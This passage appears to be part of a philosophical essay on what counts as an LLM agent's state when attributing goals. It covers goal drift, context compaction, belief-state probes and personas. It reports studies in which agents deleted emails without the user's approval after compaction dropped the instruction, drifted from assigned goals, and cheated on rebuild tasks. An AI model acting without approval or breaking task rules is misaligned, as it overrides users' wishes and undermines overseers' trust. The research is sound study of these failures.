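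The goal was in the context window throughout, so its distance from the latest token might explain the drift. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case. They then restored the user's messages but replaced the model's replies with random strings, and drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier replies, though most of the correlations used to support this explanation weren't statistically significant.

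In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Under pressure alone, all of them except GPT-4o mini stayed on the profit goal for 30 steps. They then had each model continue for ten steps from a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. The effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room where the models had to put insured patients first, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after a similar takeover.

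In another experiment, each model spent 15 steps maximising profits. Menon and colleagues then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions and left the rest of the transcript unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models switched goals immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept seeking profits, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched when it could reason in a scratchpad first.

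These results count against describing the state as just the current instruction and portfolio. Models given the same instruction can act differently if their transcripts differ, and a transcript's effect can vary with the model's weights. The context window also differs from the full history once the prompt is rewritten. The history includes the old prompt, so an observer who has it knows that someone changed the goal. The window contains only the new prompt, followed by 15 steps that contradict it. An observer who assumes the model has the full history may conclude that it disobeyed a clear change of orders. An observer could misjudge the absent-minded driver in the same way, by assuming that the driver has access to the recorder.

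### When a summary replaces the conversation

Compaction changes more of the context window than rewriting the prompt does. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the shortened text as the agent's new internal state.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent built on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". In all 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, when the program summarised the conversation at 100,000 tokens. The user then sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 of the sessions.

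The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 whose summaries dropped the instruction (37%). Repeating the instruction after compaction cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The summaries may have caused the remaining deletions in another way, since at least one summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

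In these sessions, the goal that best fits the agent's behaviour depends on what counts as its state. An observer who counts the whole conversation would expect the agent to wait for approval. If the observer counts only the new window, they would attribute the goal of clearing out unwanted emails and be less surprised by the deletions. The second attribution predicts the agent better, but it doesn't make the deletions acceptable, because the user's wishes haven't changed.

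Losses of this kind are common. In Wang and colleagues' larger tests, summaries kept an average of 17% of the instructions about how to carry out a task. In one set of transcripts, summaries of short conversations (10,000 tokens) kept about 90%. A separate program that listed the user's constraints and added them to the summary preserved more than 90%.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that summarization affects different parts of an instruction differently. In one test, an agent had to rebuild a program under three rules: it could not copy the original, use the internet, or base its work on the original code. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Averaged over all summaries, GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

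In real coding sessions, the summaries lost 6% of the user's requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover what it is building from its own files, while a rule about how to work may exist only in the conversation. This helps explain why the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed when compaction happened earlier and more often.

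Not all misconduct comes from lost rules. In Salle and colleagues' runs, cheating started before the first compaction, while the rules were still in the context window. Keeping the full record didn't guarantee better work either. When they saved the whole conversation to a file and put the file's location in the summary, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on one benchmark, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

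Designers can choose what an agent keeps when its conversation is condensed or cleared. The method in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt word for word, along with a summary and the latest action and its result. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), the agent can clear its own conversation and keep only the system prompt, the user's request and the notes it has saved. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent that is restarted every hour because it tended to become idle after a few hours, even with compaction. Five minutes before each restart, it is told to update its memory files. In each of these designs, a goal can last longer than the conversation in which the agent received it.

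### What carries over to the next conversation

According to *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025), current language models form their objectives anew from the latest prompt, so they lack the human ability to keep an aim despite distractions. The drift experiments suggest this is too simple even within a conversation, because earlier replies can outweigh the prompt. Separate conversations don't start entirely afresh either, since they all use the same weights.

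An experiment by Arghal and colleagues shows how a tendency can recur without instruction. GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square on a grid that sometimes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, the model picked it up in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. If so, we can attribute a weak pull towards keys to the weights, and expect it in the next conversation too.

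Experimenters can look for more general preferences by varying the conversation and comparing what the model says it values. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) tells a model to play a character, such as Gandalf or Gollum, and has it discuss a set topic with another copy of itself. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) looks for shifts in a model's own persona, using 20 invented users who each bring 20 topics. An observer can use a preference to predict new conversations if it survives a change of topic, but otherwise has to include the conversation in the state.

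Each new context window contains the instruction to play Gandalf, so stable answers could come from that repeated text rather than from a lasting preference in the weights. Running the same conversations without the instruction would help separate the two explanations. Consistent answers also wouldn't show that the model acts on the values it reports, although in the investment experiments the models' stated goals largely matched their drift scores.

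### Evidence from inside the model

A *probe* is a small program used to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera used probes to look for goal-directedness in 2024. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera compared networks trained on sparse feedback with networks trained on dense feedback, and treated sparse feedback as a sign of goal-directedness. With sparse feedback, a system might get a reward only on reaching a destination, while dense feedback would guide it at every step. Such a probe could detect how a network was trained without identifying any goal. It also wouldn't help much with a model whose goal comes from its latest instructions.

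Arghal and colleagues looked more specifically for the model's map of its grid and its planned moves. On 11-by-11 grids, a two-layer probe correctly identified the contents of 75.7% of squares, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe. Even on the largest grids, the estimated positions of the agent and its goal were on average less than two squares off.

After the model reasoned in its scratchpad, the accuracy of reading the map from its activity fell from about 75% to 60%, but a probe's accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. One explanation is that the activity shifts from representing the whole grid to representing the next step. The original grid is still in the context window, so the model can consult it again.

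These readings don't show that the model uses what the probe finds. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity in a single layer at the positions they had been reading, the model's moves didn't change. Its moves changed only when they altered every layer at once at certain tokens.

#### Belief states in place of raw tokens

A belief state summarises the past to predict what comes next, and small language models seem to build such summaries. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains the idea with a process that produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who starts watching partway through has to work out which step comes next.

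| Digits seen | Which step comes next | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the digit after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any of the three, equally likely | 50% | 50% |
| 1, 0 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1, equally likely | 50% | 75% |
| 0, 1 | The random digit | 50% | 0% |

All three cases give the same prediction for the next digit but different expectations about later ones, so they need different belief states. Other histories can share a belief state. After 0, 0 and after 1, 1, 0, the next digit must be the fixed 1, and the expectations about later digits are also the same.

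Shai and colleagues trained a small model on a more complicated process with 36 belief states. They could read these states from the model's activity only by combining several layers. Distances between the true beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the corresponding patterns of activity, while distances between the next-token predictions explained only 31%. The model had therefore kept distinctions that matter only for predicting later tokens.

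*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended this to six ordinary language models with up to 9 billion weights. The team gave the models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, without training them on those processes. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs from the models' activity, with a best fit between 0.83 and 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The team then edited the activity at the last ten letters, replacing the belief there with one from a different sequence. The models' predictions moved towards those that fitted the new belief, while inserting a random belief had no such effect. This is better evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that changing the activity changes the output.

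The models still fell short of ideal predictors. Qwen3.5-9B typically predicted about as well as a program that knew the process but saw only the last three to five letters. The experimenters also selected processes that the models could predict well. According to *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), several internal features in large models trained on ordinary text may together look like a belief state even if each covers only part of some other variable.

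The evidence from these experiments favours a compact state. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that belief states are usually the smallest description that predicts a process optimally. If a model treats the histories (0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) alike, a goal that distinguishes them does not help us predict the model. This gives an observer a reason, based on the system itself, to prefer goals defined over the compact state rather than the whole history.

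But none of this shows that a model has discarded the raw history. If someone asks it to repeat the first five letters of the sequence, it has to get them from the tokens or the cache, because the belief about which step comes next doesn't contain them. The investment experiments also suggest that models still use the history, because past replies affected behaviour even when the goal and the current holdings were plainly stated. A belief about a hidden process also isn't a goal, since two agents with the same belief about where the cheese is may want different things.

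### Weights, conversation or persona

An observer who has found a goal still has to decide what has it. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) sets out the candidates that Chalmers proposed in 2025:

- **The model** is the abstract function that the weights define. It is the same in every conversation and never changes during one.
- **A physical instance** is the model running on particular hardware.
- **A virtual instance** is the model running on a single conversation, whatever hardware it uses.
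- **A thread** is a series of virtual instances, each of which takes over the conversation from the one before.
- **A persona** is a character, such as a helpful assistant, that can recur in many conversations.

Chalmers proposed the thread because a service may switch models partway through a conversation, for example to one better at reasoning. If the individual were the virtual instance, the user would have talked to two individuals without noticing. *Where is the Mind?* accepts that consequence and argues for the virtual instance anyway.

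In the takeover experiments, GPT-4o mini drifts from the goal for 30 steps, and then another model continues from its transcript. If the individual is a thread, the same individual drifts and then continues on the new model. If it is a virtual instance, a new individual inherits another model's transcript. Both descriptions fit the results, but under either one we still need to know both the transcript and the weights. Qwen3-235B stayed on the goal when it had written the whole transcript itself, but drifted after taking over from GPT-4o mini. GPT-5.1 took over the same GPT-4o mini transcript and recovered.

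Compaction raises a similar question about identity. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instructions used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These instructions have the model write a summary for another language model, and later describe the summary as another model's work, even if the same weights write and read it. Someone could replace that description with "you started this task" and compare how the agent behaves. If it behaves the same way, we can predict how it will continue without settling who began the task.

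Attributing goals to a persona has the advantage of explaining what recurs across conversations. Arike and colleagues found that pressure worked best when the emails appealed to being helpful, honest or harmless, for instance by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds. Developers commonly train these aims into their models, so an observer who attributed to the assistant a standing goal of being helpful could have predicted this result, which the instruction to cut emissions doesn't explain on its own. But Chalmers doesn't favour identifying the individual with the persona, and a single model can play many personas.

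Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman use *interpretationism* to ask what ChatGPT wants. On this view, which is close to Dennett's, a system has the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of its behaviour. An interpretationist could therefore attribute the goal of being helpful to a persona and the goal of completing a particular task to one conversation, as long as each attribution explains some behaviour. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies a stricter test, which requires internal representations as well as dispositions to act. The belief-state experiments are relevant to the representations, and the drift experiments to the dispositions.

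Others doubt that any of the candidates has goals. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the view that language models are like printing presses or photocopiers, which pass on information without creating any. In response to the objection that models write new sentences, they argue that new text can still inherit its meaning from human writing. But they also argue that cases in which a model seems to use words to refer to something new pose a separate challenge to the view. Even if the printing-press view is right, we still need to know what is in the email agent's window to tell whether it will delete anything.

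### A task that exists only in a notes file

Suppose an office runs an agent that restarts every hour with an empty context window. Its system prompt contains one instruction, to open notes.md and do the task in it. The task is to find the cheapest printer paper that can arrive by Friday, but not to order it until Dana approves. No other text mentions paper.

Even the type of file matters here. *Memorix* (2026) explains that agent programs load rule files such as AGENTS.md into the window before work begins, while an ordinary file enters only when the agent reads it. Since notes.md is an ordinary file, the window contains nothing about paper at first.

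| What counts as the agent | Goal we can attribute | What it predicts | A test of the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | Carry out the instructions in the window | The same model will look for paper, book a room or write code, depending on its instructions | Give copies of the model different notes files |
| Weights and window, before reading | Do the task in notes.md, whatever it is | It will open the file | Replace the task before the agent opens the file |
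| Weights and window, after reading | Find the paper | It will keep comparing prices even if the file disappears | Delete the file but leave the window alone |
| Weights, window and file | Find the paper, across restarts | It will resume the search every hour | Clear the window but leave the file alone |

Some of the attributions in the table are compatible because they support different predictions. We can use the weights to predict what the model would do with many different files, the window to predict what it is likely to do in the next few minutes, and the window and file together to predict what it will do for the rest of the day. An observer makes a mistake by using an attribution for a prediction that depends on something the attribution leaves out. For example, it is wrong to attribute the goal of finding paper to the weights and window before the agent reads the file. If someone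 replaced the task in the file with booking a meeting room, nothing in the window would lead the agent to look for paper.

Which memory we count affects our predictions when the context window and the file contain different tasks. Suppose the agent has read the file and is comparing paper prices when someone secretly changes the task in the file to booking a meeting room. If the agent doesn't reread the file, it should keep looking for paper until the hour ends and then start looking for a room. An observer could predict the first part from the window and the second from the file. An observer who counts both as the agent's memory will find two conflicting tasks in it, and needs to know when the agent consults each to predict what it will do.

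This experiment does not show whether the agent, while comparing prices, wants the paper for its own sake or wants to do whatever the file asks and believes that the file still asks for paper. A researcher could test this by telling the agent that someone has changed notes.md, without telling it how. If the agent wants to do whatever the file asks, it should stop and reread the file, but if it simply wants the paper, it has no reason to stop.

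We should test the weights separately. Replacing the model while keeping the window and file would show how far the search depends on that model. Telling the model to delete the office's backups instead would show whether obedience is the right goal to attribute to the weights. If the model refuses, it must have some other tendency that can override the instruction, and we should include that tendency in the attribution.

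*AI Wellbeing* (2025) proposes that, for an agent that keeps its memories as sentences, the best candidate for a desire is a sentence in that memory stating what the agent desires. This is plausible for notes.md because the agent reads the file every hour and acts on it. It would be much less plausible for an identical sentence in a file the agent never opens, like the robot's unread log.

The boundary matters for the rule about Dana's approval. As long as the rule is in notes.md, the agent can recover it after every restart. Suppose instead that Dana mentions the rule only in conversation, and the agent saves a note about the cheapest supplier but not about the approval. After the restart, we should expect the agent to keep looking for paper, but we have no reason to expect it to wait for Dana's approval.
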